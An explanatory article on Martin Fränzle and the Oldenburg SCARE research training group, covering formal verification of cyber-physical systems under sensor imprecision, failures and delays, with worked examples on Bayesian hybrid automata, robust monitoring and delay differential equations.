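# Martin Fränzle and the SCARE research training group on system correctness under adverse conditions

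## What SCARE set out to prove, and Fränzle's part in it

SCARE (System Correctness under Adverse Conditions) was a doctoral research programme in computer science at the University of Oldenburg in Germany. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded it from 2012 to 2021 as Research Training Group GRK 1765. Its members studied how to prove that a computer-controlled system, such as a car, behaves safely when its sensors are imprecise, its parts fail or its surroundings change. Martin Fränzle, a computer scientist who specialises in systems that combine software with physical motion, was one of its two co-speakers and a supervisor of more than a third of its doctoral projects.

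Mathematical proofs about computers are much older than SCARE. *System correctness under adverse conditions*, by Olderog, Fränzle and Theel, traces them back to papers by Alan Turing, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare on proofs about single programs. In Hoare's notation, {p} S {q} means that if condition p holds before the program S runs, condition q holds after it. A program that sorts a list depends little on its surroundings, but the software in a car depends on brakes that wear, roads that get wet and drivers who behave oddly, so a proof about the car must start from assumptions about all of these. If one of those assumptions is false, the proof is still mathematically valid, but nobody can rely on it for that car.

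### The correctness formula

SCARE's members wrote their problem as one line:

Asm ⊢ (Env ∥ Sys) sat Spec

The University of Oldenburg's *Research Idea* page explains the symbols with a car in traffic. Sys is the system, here the car itself. Env is its environment, the other vehicles and the road. The symbol ∥ stands for parallel composition, meaning that the two run at the same time and affect each other. Spec is the specification, a precise statement of how the system must behave, here that the car must never collide. The word sat is short for "satisfies". Asm is the set of assumptions, here that the brakes work within certain tolerances, and ⊢ marks validity, meaning that whenever the assumptions hold, so does everything to the right of the sign. System correctness in this sense is a property of the car and its traffic together, not of the car's software alone.

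The older kind of proof has the same form. There, Sys is a program, Env is the set of its possible inputs, and Spec is a pair of conditions, one for before the run and one for after. Asm might be the assumption that the program never reads past the end of an array.

An example with made-up figures shows how much depends on Asm. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle 30 metres ahead. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If Asm includes the claim that the brakes always deliver at least 8 m/s², the car needs at most 400/16 = 25 metres, and collision freedom follows. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres and hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but its assumption was false. The designers could have made the weaker assumption of at least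 5 m/s², which is more likely to be true, but then the proof works only for speeds up to about 17 metres per second, and the car has to drive more slowly in all weathers.

One way out is to change what "satisfies" means. In the classical reading, sat is a yes-or-no relation. SCARE's plan allowed two other readings, that the specification "holds with a certain deviation" or "holds with a certain probability". A stricter specification for the same car might require it to stop at least 5 metres short of the obstacle. With brakes at 7.5 m/s², it stops about 3.3 metres short. The yes-or-no reading counts this as a failure, just as it would a crash, whereas a metric reading gives a deviation of about 1.7 metres. If the brakes reach 8 m/s² in 999 stops out of 1,000, the specification holds with a probability of at least 0.999. The probabilistic reading also needs a new assumption about how often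 the brakes fall short.

### How such a proof works

The two main kinds of specification are safety and liveness properties. A safety property, such as collision freedom, requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a car waiting at a junction gets across. The difference matters because a car that never leaves the garage avoids collisions but never gets across the junction. It also affects the method of proof, because a finite run that ends in a crash refutes collision freedom, but no finite run can refute a liveness property, since the good event might still come.

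Proving anything about a car requires a model that covers both the software's decisions and the physics. Fränzle's field mostly uses hybrid automata, which have a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for switching between them. The car above could have a cruising mode, in which its speed stays constant, and a braking mode, in which its speed falls by 8 metres per second every second. A rule would switch it from cruising to braking when the gap shrinks to 30 metres.

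Model checking automatically examines all behaviours of such a model to decide whether it satisfies a specification, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody thought of trying. A hybrid automaton has infinitely many states, because speed and position can take any value in a range, so a program cannot check them one by one. Instead, it works with constraints that describe whole sets of states. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether logical combinations of constraints, such as equations and inequalities, can be met. The user describes a violation and asks whether it is possible. For the car, the question is whether there are numbers with v = 20, a ≥ 8, d ≥ 30 and v² = 2ad, where d is the braking distance. There are none, because 2ad is at least 2 × 8 × 30 = 480 and v² is only 400, so the crash is impossible if a ≥ 8. If the user assumes only a ≥ 5, the solver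 can return a = 5 and d = 40, a concrete example of a crash.

### The three adverse conditions

SCARE's members sorted the ways a proof can fail in practice into three groups. The first is limited knowledge, where the system has incomplete or imprecise information about its environment. For example, the car above needs 25 metres to stop, so it could hit an obstacle 24 metres away if its distance sensor reads 26. Fränzle's main answer to this condition is a model called the Bayesian hybrid automaton, which tracks both the actual state and the system's estimate of it.

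Unpredictable behaviour covers errors and failures inside the system as well as surprises from outside it. One hardware example is Negative Bias Temperature Instability, an ageing effect in transistors that may develop after a chip has passed every factory check. Olderog and colleagues describe how it can cause timing failures while a system is running. A SCARE project by Stephan Adolf and Wolfgang Nebel produced a simplified model of the effect that is faster to compute with than traditional models.

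The remaining condition is change in the structure of the system or its environment. Cars that exchange radio messages form a network whose links appear and vanish as the cars move, so a message's route may disappear before the message arrives. The final report abstract in the DFG's *GRK 1765* entry lists reliable routing in such networks among the programme's highlights.

Each condition affects a different part of the formula. The University of Oldenburg's *Research Questions and Themes* page ties limited knowledge to the interplay of Env and Asm, and unpredictable behaviour to the choice of assumptions and of a suitable sat. For changing structure, the question is whether sat still holds when Env and Sys themselves change, for instance when the number of agents changes. The conditions can also overlap, as when a car that loses a radio link also loses some of its knowledge.

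This scheme treats people as part of an environment that behaves unpredictably, so in the formula the driver of the next car is a component of Env. There is no fourth condition for human error, misuse or misunderstanding. Fränzle has worked on people who operate machines, but his research on the safety of operator assistance, at sea and on the road, belongs to a separate centre for socio-technical systems, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Prof. Dr. Martin Fränzle* page.

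### Dates, phases and supervision

The DFG approved the programme in November 2011, and it started on 1 October 2012. The University of Oldenburg's announcement *A theory that withstands adversity*, published before the start, describes the original plan for eight professors, 15 doctoral students arriving in three groups, and four and a half years of funding. In it, Ernst-Rüdiger Olderog, who led the group, said that the biggest challenge would be to model the adverse circumstances. This matters because a proof can only cover disturbances that someone has modelled.

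A second phase ran from 1 April 2017 to 30 September 2021. According to the University of Oldenburg's *SCARE-2 (2017-2021)* page, Oliver Kramer joined as a supervisor for machine learning and Sibylle Fröschle for the interplay of safety and security. The new topics included object recognition by inherently inexact classifiers, and systems that re-verify themselves during operation without human help. The programme includes security because an attacker can make a functionally correct system misbehave, a risk stated in the project description in the DFG's *GRK 1765* entry. The two phases lasted nine years in total, the longest that the DFG supports any research training group. Some members received individual extensions to March 2022.

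The scheme for doctoral researchers had four parts, which the University of Oldenburg's *Supervision* page calls Levelling, Bonding, Progress and Exchange. Levelling meant seminars, language courses and child care, so that people from different backgrounds could start on equal terms. Bonding covered the graduate seminar, peer coaching, a common room and an elected speaker for the doctoral researchers. Under Progress, each researcher formed a personal committee with two peers, whom the researcher could choose. It met at least every six months throughout the doctorate to review progress since the last meeting and decide what to do next. Researchers also had a formal thesis proposal, and an internal colloquium at the end of the third year. Under Exchange, the group hosted guest researchers in Oldenburg and sent doctoral researchers abroad for up to two months. Every thesis had to address at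 least one adverse condition through modelling, verification and analysis, or methods for constructing correct systems.

### Fränzle's role

Olderog was SCARE's speaker, the professor who represents such a group to the DFG. Fränzle was a co-speaker, along with Oliver Theel, who works on distributed systems and fault tolerance. Fränzle did not supervise large parts of SCARE, such as the work on Petri nets (a graphical model of processes that run side by side) and most of the work on graph programs.

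His share is still considerable. The University of Oldenburg's *Current and Completed PhD Projects* page lists 34 projects and names Fränzle as a supervisor of 13. He is the only supervisor of two, those of Erzana Berani on delay differential equations and Farzaneh Moradkhani on systems with machine-learnt components, and the first-named supervisor of four more:

- Saifullah Khan, on communication between cars
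- Yang Gao, on the verification of systems with random behaviour
- Peter Nazier Mosaad, on delay differential equations
- Paul Kröger, on joining formal methods with metrology, the science of measurement

His name comes second in the other seven. They include Heinrich Ody's and Maike Schwammberger's theses on traffic manoeuvres, both with Olderog as first supervisor, and Nils Worzyk's thesis on inputs that fool neural networks.

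The projects page gives defence dates for 16 of the 34, the latest in August 2021. Sixteen is a minimum for the number of completed doctorates, because these lists may be out of date. The University of Oldenburg's *Doctorands* page still lists eleven people as currently funded by SCARE, although the funding ended years ago.

Fränzle studied informatics, mathematics and logic in Kiel and received his doctorate there in 1997. He also trained and worked as a paramedic in Kiel. After a first period in Oldenburg and two years as an associate professor at the Technical University of Denmark, he returned to Oldenburg in 2004 as a professor and head of the Hybrid Systems group. From 2004 to 2015 he also coordinated the hybrid-systems part of AVACS, a large DFG-funded research centre for automatic verification. In 2020 and 2021, SCARE's last years, he was the university's vice president for research,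 transfer and digitalisation. Since April 2022 he has headed the group Foundations and Applications of Systems of Cyber-Physical Systems, and the German version of his University of Oldenburg page still listed him in this post in June 2026.

Fränzle studies how to model, verify and synthesise systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous physical change. Synthesis means deriving a correct controller automatically, rather than checking an existing one. Part of his work is close to SCARE's own aim, as he looks for proofs of correctness that remain valid under disturbances such as manufacturing tolerances or incomplete information. He also works on solver technology. Christian Herde, Tino Teige, Andreas Eggers and Karsten Scheibler developed the solver iSAT as his doctoral students, some years before SCARE began. It handles nonlinear arithmetic, including functions such as sine and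 the exponential, for which no algorithm can settle every case. The four recount its history in a 2026 volume of essays for Fränzle's 60th birthday. According to their abstract on the page for the University of Oldenburg's *Colloquium on Design and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, iSAT is now one of the engines of a commercial product for testing and verifying embedded systems.

### From correctness to explanation: CAUSE

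In May 2024 the DFG approved another training group with Fränzle as a co-speaker. CAUSE (Concepts and Algorithms for – and Usage of – Self-Explaining Digitally Controlled Systems) is a joint project of Hamburg University of Technology, the University of Bremen and the University of Oldenburg. Görschwin Fey in Hamburg is the speaker, and Rolf Drechsler in Bremen is the other co-speaker. TU Hamburg (2024) put the funding at around eleven million euros over five years, and a later TU Hamburg fact sheet dates the grant from November 2024 to October 2029. The shared example is wind farm control in a modern power grid, where an operator facing an unexpected fault needs to know why the system did what it did. The CAUSE website announces four cohorts of eight to ten doctoral researchers.

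CAUSE is connected with SCARE through the problem of information that engineers fail to write down. The DFG's *GRK 2972* entry argues for CAUSE on the grounds that specifications and contracts between components don't contain everything an engineer needs to know, and that many faults come from misunderstandings between subsystems. CAUSE proposes that systems supply the missing information themselves, to developers, users or other machines.

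Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler gave this idea a formal shape in 2022, which Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, summarise. An explanation involves a model M of how the system behaves, a belief B about the present situation and a target T, the event that needs explaining. The addressee A has a model and a belief of its own, M_A and B_A, and cannot derive T from them. The explaining system then sends a piece of information X such that

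M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

which means that T follows once A has added X to its beliefs. If A holds a false belief, X has to overwrite it, and the explanation is then a counterfactual one.

Dominik and Drechsler's example is a small program that stores a number in a processor's memory. It runs without error at addresses 0, 12 and 24 but throws an error at 34. The explanation is that the instruction needs an address divisible by four, which 34 is not. The counterfactual version adds that 24 caused no error because it is divisible by four. Dominik and Drechsler leave larger cases to future work. They also argue that understanding how a system works builds trust more effectively than blind reliance on a formal proof, but they offer no experiment to support this. An explanation cannot replace a proof, since it accounts for one event or one kind of event and does not rule out others.

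By late 2026 CAUSE was two years old. Fey and Fränzle set out its aims at the opening symposium in Hamburg in June 2025 (Martino, 2025, *Opening Symposium of the CAUSE Graduate School concludes at TUHH*). A second cohort had joined by the retreat of February 2026. After the retreat, according to Fey (2026) in *CAUSE Retreat 2026*, the group turned to explanations that cross several levels of a system and to the logical foundations of self-explanation. Maike Schwammberger gave the keynote on self-explainable autonomous systems at the group's June meeting in Oldenburg (Thoben, 2026, *CAUSE Working Meeting in Oldenburg*). She had defended a SCARE thesis under Olderog and Fränzle six years earlier.

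## Deciding safely with imprecise sensors

No sensor measures positions exactly. Engineers compensate by combining repeated measurements, so that random errors partly cancel out. Paul Kröger and Fränzle argue in *Bayesian Hybrid Automata* (2022) that standard hybrid automata leave this practice out, so an analysis based on them gives the wrong verdict on a well-built system. Kröger worked on the problem in his SCARE project and first made the argument with Fränzle in *The Demon, the Gambler, and the Engineer* (2018). *Guess What I'm Doing!* (2020) turned to systems that have to infer each other's decisions, and the 2022 article gives the full formal definition of Bayesian hybrid automata.

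### Three models of a car and an obstacle

An automated car drives along its lane at a constant speed of one distance unit per time unit. A parked car 73.75 units ahead may stick out into the lane, and oncoming traffic leaves no room to swerve, so the automated car can only keep going or stop. There is room to pass if the automated car's sideways position, y_E, is greater than the parked car's, y_O. Otherwise, driving on ends in a crash. The automated car has exact values for everything except y_O, which it measures once per time unit.

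Safety here means that the car never reaches the obstacle when there is no room to pass, and liveness means that it eventually passes when there is room. Kröger and Fränzle model the car in three standard ways, each as a hybrid automaton with the modes "run" and "stop".

In the nominal model, every reading equals the true value. The car is then perfectly safe and perfectly live, which is too optimistic because real readings can be wrong.

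The demonic model assumes the worst case. Each reading can be off by any amount up to a bound ε, as if an opponent chose the error. The car passes only if y_E exceeds the reading by more than a safety margin δ. If δ is at least ε, the car is safe, but it may never pass. Suppose y_E is 9.875, y_O is 8.1, and ε and δ are both 1. The car has room to pass, but the opponent can make every reading 9.1. Adding the margin gives 10.1, which is more than y_E, so the car waits forever. Kröger and Fränzle write that the model makes liveness impossible, but their own table of results shows that liveness holds when the gap between the two positions is larger than δ + ε, which is 2 units here.

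The stochastic model draws each error from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The car again compares its latest reading with y_E and a margin. Occasionally a reading is badly wrong, so a car that should stand still has the same small chance of moving at every step. Each mistaken move brings it a little closer to the obstacle, and over time the probability of a collision approaches 1.

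The car does not accumulate evidence in any of these models. In the demonic model, the same error can recur in the same direction forever, and in the stochastic model, the car discards each reading as soon as the next one arrives. The stochastic verdict is correct for such a car, but Kröger and Fränzle object that engineers routinely build cars that make better use of their readings.

### Combining the readings

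The standard tool for this is the Kálmán filter, a method that Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. For the parked car it needs only two numbers, the current estimate ŷ of the obstacle's position and the precision ρ of that estimate. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it grows as the uncertainty shrinks. When a new reading m with precision ρ_m arrives, the filter computes

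ρ′ = ρ + ρ_m

ŷ′ = (ρ·ŷ + ρ_m·m) / ρ′

The new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the new reading, weighted by precision, and its precision is the sum of their precisions. Kröger and Fränzle don't state how imprecise their sensor is, so this example assumes a standard deviation of 2 units. Each reading then has a precision of 0.25. If the first reading is 7 and the second is 9, the estimate becomes 8 and its precision 0.5. After 16 readings the precision is 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5.

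The car then drives on only if the probability that it has room is at least θ, a threshold the designer chooses. This rule is the same as keeping a safety margin that shrinks as the estimate becomes more precise. With θ = 0.9, the margin is about 1.28 standard deviations of the estimate, or 2.56 units after one reading and 0.64 after 16.

Kröger and Fränzle put the obstacle at 8.1 and the car at 9.875 in the safe case and 6.875 in the unsafe one. In the safe case, a car with one reading drives on if that reading is below 9.875 − 2.56, or about 7.31. The reading must therefore be at least 0.79 too low, which happens about 35% of the time. After 16 readings, the estimate only has to be below 9.23, and it nearly always is. The same calculation gives the table's figures for the unsafe case.

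| With a sensor deviation of 2 and θ = 0.9 | After 1 reading | After 16 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe case: drives on (right) | 35% | 98.8% |
| Safe case: stops (wrong) | 65% | 1.2% |
| Unsafe case: stops (right) | 97.1% | 99.99% |
| Unsafe case: drives on (wrong) | 2.9% | 0.01% |

A car that uses only its latest reading, with the same margin of 2.56, keeps the error rates in the first column. In the safe case it moves in about a third of all time steps and takes about 213 time units to reach the obstacle, instead of 74. In the unsafe case it moves in 2.9% of the steps and hits the obstacle after about 2,500 time units on average. With the filter, both kinds of mistake become rarer as the car takes more readings.

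Kröger and Fränzle simulated both controllers with θ = 0.9, averaging over 3,000 runs. In the safe case, the share of filtered cars that were moving rose quickly towards 100%, while the unfiltered cars stuttered along at a constant rate and passed much later. In the unsafe case, the filtered cars almost always stopped, and their collision probability stayed very small throughout, while the unfiltered cars' collision probability kept growing.

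This example doesn't require a new kind of automaton, because a standard stochastic hybrid automaton can hold ŷ and ρ as two extra variables. Kröger and Fränzle build one that does. Their stronger claim, that standard automata cannot express good engineering practice in general, depends on a case where two numbers aren't enough.

### Guessing what another ship will do

Two ships approach each other in a narrow channel with a single passing place. Ship O arrives first and heads for one shore if its sideways position is below 0 and for the other if it is 0 or above. Ship E has to take the opposite side, but the ships don't communicate, so E must infer O's choice from noisy measurements of O's position. E turns only if one of the two choices has a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise it makes an emergency stop.

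Suppose that E's estimate of O's position is a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about 27% of the curve lies below 0. O drifts one unit per time step, towards the negative shore if it is below 0 and towards the positive shore if it is above. After two time steps without a new measurement, the curve has split into two pieces, one below −2 and the other above 2. The overall mean is about 1.2, so a filter that kept only a mean and a precision would report a position where O cannot be.

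E's estimate is now a mixture, meaning a weighted sum of several distributions, one for each decision that O may have taken. Further decisions can split the pieces again, so no fixed number of variables is sure to be enough. Kröger and Fränzle therefore make probability distributions part of the automaton's state. Their Bayesian hybrid automaton consists of three automata that run together:

- The observed automaton represents ship O, which knows its own position exactly. It is an ordinary hybrid automaton.
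- The estimate automaton has the same modes and rules as the observed one, but it applies them to a distribution of possible positions instead of a single position.
- The controller automaton represents ship E. Its switching rules can refer to probabilities, such as "turn if the probability that O is below 0 is at least 0.8".

At each step, the observed automaton moves first, then the estimate automaton, then the controller automaton. The estimate automaton splits the distribution wherever O's rules would send parts of it into different modes, and repeats this until no further switch is possible. It then moves each piece according to the motion in that piece's mode. Finally, it combines each piece with a new measurement using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

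The 2022 definition makes strong assumptions. E must know O's decision rule exactly and can be uncertain only about the position the rule depends on. O must ignore E, because if both ships watched each other, each would need an estimate of the other's estimate, which the definition does not cover. O must also keep a constant speed in each mode, because more complicated motion would deform the bell curves.

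Kröger and Fränzle acknowledge that the ships would not need estimates if every system transmitted its measurements and decisions. But this costs money, raises privacy problems, and fails with people, who can't transmit a full account of what they perceive and wouldn't want to. Kröger and Fränzle also don't think that replacing the filter with a neural network would avoid the difficulty, since the network's outputs are also something like probabilities, and a proof would have to deal with them in much the same way.

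### Bias and the remaining risk

The filter only works against errors that vary from one reading to the next. Averaging doesn't help if a badly calibrated sensor is off by the same amount every time. Suppose the illustrative sensor always places the parked car 2 units too low, on top of its random error. In the unsafe case, its readings then centre on 6.1 instead of 8.1, and the automated car at 6.875 appears to have room. The chance of wrongly driving on rises from 19% after one reading to 61% after 16 and more than 99% after 100, because more readings shrink the margin around an estimate that remains wrong.

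Some risk remains even with an unbiased sensor. The threshold of 0.9 limits the chance of a wrong start to 10% for each decision, not for the whole trip. More readings reduce that chance only if the true position is clearly on one side. If y_E and y_O were exactly equal, the car would have a 10% chance of driving on at any step, however many readings it had taken. A higher threshold lowers the risk but delays the decision. With θ = 0.999, a car in the safe case would have only a 68% chance of driving on after 16 readings, compared with 98.8% at θ = 0.9.

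The ships have the same difficulty to a greater degree, because O starts exactly on the dividing line in Kröger and Fränzle's formal example. Measurements taken before O turns are as likely to fall on one side as the other. If E decided on those alone, it would stop in 60% of cases, take the correct side in 20% and steer for the same shore as O in the remaining 20%. Better sensors wouldn't change these figures, but a rule that makes O keep clear of the line would help, as would one that lets E wait until O has visibly turned.

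### The missing verification tool

A more faithful model is also harder to analyse. In the worst case, every piece of a mixture splits in two at each step, giving 1,024 pieces after ten steps and more than a billion after 30. Kröger and Fränzle limit this growth by merging all pieces that belong to the same mode, which leaves at most four in the ship example. But the merged piece is still a sum of many curves, and merging saves effort only if that sum can be written compactly, which they point out isn't always possible.

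Exhaustive verification is harder still. Existing methods for stochastic hybrid automata compute how probability spreads over a system's possible states. In a Bayesian hybrid automaton, each state contains a probability distribution, so a verifier would have to handle distributions over distributions. Kröger and Fränzle knew of no tool or data structure that could do this.

They proposed statistical model checking instead, which means running many random simulations of the system and drawing a statistical conclusion from the results. A simulator could store each mixture as a list of clipped bell curves. For more complicated motion, it could use a cloud of sample points, or particles, each moving as ship O would. The conclusion is weaker than a proof. If 3,000 runs produce no collision, the probability of one is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million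 with the same confidence takes about three million runs without a collision.

Other researchers have also combined hybrid systems with uncertain estimates, some of them earlier. Kröger and Fränzle credit Ding, Abate and Tomlin, who in 2013 used Bayesian filtering to construct controllers with the greatest probability of staying safe. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) computes lower bounds on that probability with two methods, one of which uses mixtures of bell curves. These methods produce a controller for a given safety goal, whereas Kröger and Fränzle want to analyse a whole system whose controller already exists.

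One way to avoid growing mixtures is to store less. In *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (2023), a robot's estimate consists of a mean and a covariance matrix, which change smoothly between measurements and jump whenever a reading arrives. This takes little enough computation for a safety filter on a moving robot, but a single mean has the problem of the ship at 1.2. In *Max-Entropy Moment Filtering for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Iwasaki, K. C. and colleagues (2026) keep a limited set of moments, summary numbers such as the mean and the variance, and reconstruct the distribution that fits them while assuming as little else as possible. Their example is a bouncing ball with random disturbances, whose distribution stops being a bell curve when the ball hits the ground.

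In 2022 Kröger and Fränzle wrote that work on their simulation technique was just beginning in Oldenburg. The bibliography page *Paul Kröger*, which lists his papers up to 2024, contains no later title that refers to Bayesian hybrid automata and no doctoral thesis. The University of Oldenburg's page *M. Sc. Paul Kröger*, last changed in December 2025, still gives a master's degree as his title. Tools for conventional stochastic hybrid automata have meanwhile become easier to use. *Modeling Uncertainty* (Blohm, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) translates models from Simulink, a widely used industrial design program, into such automata and applies statistical model checking to a heating control system that sometimes loses its sensor signal. Each state of these automata consists of a mode and a fixed set of numbers, so it can't hold the mixtures of the ship example.

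### Monitors that allow for sensor error

Since 2022, Fränzle and Kröger have also worked with Bernd Finkbeiner and Florian Kohn of the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Saarbrücken on monitors, which Heinrich Ody had already worked on in SCARE. A monitor is a program that watches a running system and raises an alarm when the system violates its specification. Monitoring has to cope with the same imprecise sensors, but it doesn't require examining every possible behaviour in advance.

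*A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2022) follows the ISO 5725 standard and splits a sensor's error into a bias, which is a fixed but unknown offset, and a random part that changes with each reading. Both have known limits. Suppose each part is at most 0.5 and two successive readings are 3 and 5. A monitor that treats the errors as unrelated, each up to 1, can conclude only that the true value rose by between 0 and 4. A second monitor that accounts for the shared offset can cancel it out and conclude that the rise was between 1 and 3. If the specification requires a rise of at least 1, only the second monitor can confirm it.

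In the published review of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, a referee asked how anyone knows the limits and whether the method is still sound if the numbers are guesses. Finkbeiner and colleagues answer in the article that data sheets routinely give both limits. They treat a data sheet as a contract between the sensor's maker and its user, and their conclusions hold only if the sensor stays within those limits. In SCARE's formula, the limits belong to Asm.

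Memory is the other difficulty. In *Stream-based Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2024), Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues introduce RLola, a monitoring language that gives every source of error its own symbol. A value between 2 and 6 becomes 4 + 2e, where e is between −1 and 1. Subtracting the value from itself then gives 0, whereas plain interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But every new reading adds a symbol, so a monitor that runs for months would run out of memory. For many specifications RLola can combine the symbols without any loss, but later readings then no longer correct earlier verdicts. A robot that stands still and measures its position repeatedly could narrow down where it was, but the monitor would have to keep all the old equations. Finkbeiner and colleagues chose constant memory, so RLola loses part of the accumulated evidence that Bayesian hybrid automata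 were meant to capture.

A later paper by Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026), extends the method to specifications whose symbols cannot be combined exactly. It uses over-approximation, which replaces the set of possible values with a simpler set that contains all of them and perhaps some impossible ones. In the paper's example, a factory robot must not go beyond position 4 and calculates its position from noisy speed measurements. After four seconds, the calculated position is 2.51, give or take 0.44, and the formula already contains four error symbols. Over-approximation keeps the number of symbols bounded, but it widens the range of possible positions. That range can cross the limit when the robot hasn't, so the monitor may raise false alarms.

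## Proving safety when feedback is late or events are random

An exact measurement can still mislead a controller if it arrives late. Suppose a car is x metres to the left of a line and steers back towards it at a speed proportional to x, so that x′(t) = −x(t), where x′ is the rate of change. Starting from x = 1, the car gets ever closer to the line but never crosses it. If the controller instead works with positions that are one second old, the equation becomes

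x′(t) = −x(t−1), with x = 1 up to time 0

This is a delay differential equation, in which the present rate of change depends on past states. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues used these two equations to show why delay matters in their 2016 talk *Verification of Delayed Differential Dynamics Based on Validated Simulation*. For the first second the controller receives x = 1, so the car moves at a constant speed and reaches the line at time 1. It should stop there, but the controller is still receiving positions from one second earlier and keeps steering. At time 2 the car is at −0.5, half a metre past the line. If there is a kerb 0.3 metres past the line, the first equation yields a valid proof that the car never touches it, but the real car hits it.

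The car's swings across the line die out if the delay is below π/2 seconds, or about 1.57, and grow if it is above that. Even so, designers have traditionally modelled the link between a controller and the machine it controls as free of delay, according to *Taming Delays in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhan and Chen, 2020).

### Storing the past as polynomials

Suppose two cars are both on the line at time 1, but one has just come from x = 1 and the other has been on the line all along. The first will overshoot to −0.5 and the second will stay where it is, so the current position isn't enough to predict a car's motion. The prediction needs the position at every moment of the last second, which is infinitely many numbers, whereas a state of a hybrid automaton holds only a mode and a fixed number of values. Engineers sometimes replace the delay with a few extra variables (Padé approximation), but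 Feng, Chen and colleagues (2019) warn in *Taming Delays in Dynamical Systems* that this can hide whether the original system is stable.

Peter Nazier Mosaad worked on this problem in his SCARE thesis. The first method, from Zou, Fränzle and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Verification of Stability and Safety for Delay Differential Equations*, with Mosaad as a co-author, describes each stretch of history by a polynomial. For the car, each second follows from the one before by integration:

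| Second | Position after s seconds of it |
|---|---|
| First | 1 − s |
| Second | −s + s²/2 |
| Third | −1/2 + s²/2 − s³/6 |

The polynomials get longer every second, so the method fixes their length and lets coefficients be intervals. If the polynomials stop at s², the last row of the table becomes −1/2 + c·s², with c between 1/3 and 1/2. This over-approximates the true curve.

The same rule turns one list of coefficients into the next every second, so the delay equation becomes a system that moves in steps and has a finite list of numbers as its state. The solver iSAT can analyse this system, and proofs about it can cover unlimited time. However, the rate of change may depend only on the delayed state, which rules out a car that also reacts to its current position. The user also has to choose the form of the polynomials in advance, and a poor choice may lead to no proof.

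Mosaad (2019), in *Handling Delay Differential Equations in Automatic Verification*, extended the method to specifications with deadlines, such as a requirement that the car be back within 10 centimetres of the line five seconds after a disturbance. The thesis also covers a technique for some delay equations, those for which the edge of the set of starting states determines the edge of the set of reachable states. A program can then follow the edge and ignore the interior. The technique also yields under-approximations, which contain only states the system can reach, so an unsafe state among them is never a false alarm. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) extended the edge technique to systems with disturbances that vary over time.

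### Simulations with guaranteed error bounds

Chen, Fränzle and colleagues removed the first restriction in *Validated Simulation-Based Verification of Delayed Differential Dynamics* (2016). Their method accepts equations that depend on the present state and several past ones, but its proofs cover only a limited time span. It simulates one trajectory and surrounds it with a tube wide enough to contain every trajectory that starts nearby.

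Suppose the car has stood still for the past second, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The simulation starts in the middle, at 1, and moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so its first step leads to 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. The true speed may differ from the simulated one by up to 0.1, so the radius of the tube grows from 0.1 to 0.11. The tube now runs from 0.79 to 1.01, while the true positions run from 0.81 to 0.99. By time 1 the tube extends 0.2 to either side of the line, although the car is then exactly on the line wherever in that range it started. The tube is too wide because the calculation treats the errors in the current position and the delayed measurement as unrelated.

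The tube's growth is harder to calculate for a nonlinear equation. At each step, a solver has to find a growth rate large enough for every present state in the tube, every delayed state and every moment during the step. Chen and colleagues used HySAT II, which runs the iSAT algorithm. The growth rate it finds may be larger than necessary but is never too small.

Earlier methods for equations without delay also put tubes around simulations, but some assumed that the simulator was accurate. Chen and colleagues give an example where it isn't, an equation whose rate of change has a tall, narrow spike. A standard solver in the mathematical software Matlab detected the spike with a maximum step of 0.01 but missed it with a maximum step of 0.1.

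Once the tube is complete, the program compares it with the unsafe states. If they don't overlap, every trajectory from that group of starting states is safe. If a whole cross-section of the tube is unsafe, the system is unsafe. Otherwise the program splits the starting states into smaller groups and tries again, and it returns "unknown" if the groups become smaller than a limit the user sets.

The main test was a model of a population whose growth responds late to crowding:

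N′(t) = N(t)·[1 − N(t−r)]

Here N is the population as a fraction of what the environment can support. With r = 1.3 and starting values from 0.5 to 1.5, the program checked whether N could exceed 1.6 within five seconds. It first split the range of starting values in half, and both tubes crossed the limit. It then split each half again, and all four new tubes stayed below 1.6, so the proof took six simulations. With r = 1.7 and starting values between 0.4 and 0.45, the program proved that N does exceed 1.6.

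The program needed 17 simulations for a model of bacteria growing in a tank. The largest test was a gene model with five variables and five delays, in which every step required an optimisation over 23 variables. The program proved that the amount of one molecule in this model could fall below zero within two seconds. A real cell can't contain a negative amount of a molecule, so the fault lies in the model's hypothetical settings. Each test took at most a few minutes.

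### From a few seconds to unlimited time

A proof of safety for the first five seconds doesn't establish safety after that. Feng and colleagues, again including Fränzle, found a way to calculate how much time a proof must cover for its result to hold at all later times as well. For the car, they would look for solutions of the form e^(zt), which requires z = −e^(−z). This equation has infinitely many complex solutions, and the largest real part among them is about −0.318. The car's swings therefore shrink roughly like e^(−0.318t).

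Classical theory guarantees that |x(t)| ≤ K·e^(−0.3t) for some constant K, but it doesn't give the value of K. Feng and colleagues calculate it. If K were 3, the car would stay within 0.6 metres of the line after about 5.4 seconds. The 2016 method would then only have to cover the first 5.4 seconds to show that the car never hits a kerb 0.6 metres past the line.

For nonlinear equations, this works only near a steady state, so the user must first prove that the system gets close enough to one. Also, the real part comes from a numerical package whose error shrinks with its step size, which is a weaker guarantee than the 2016 method's error bounds.

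### Delays that are spread over time

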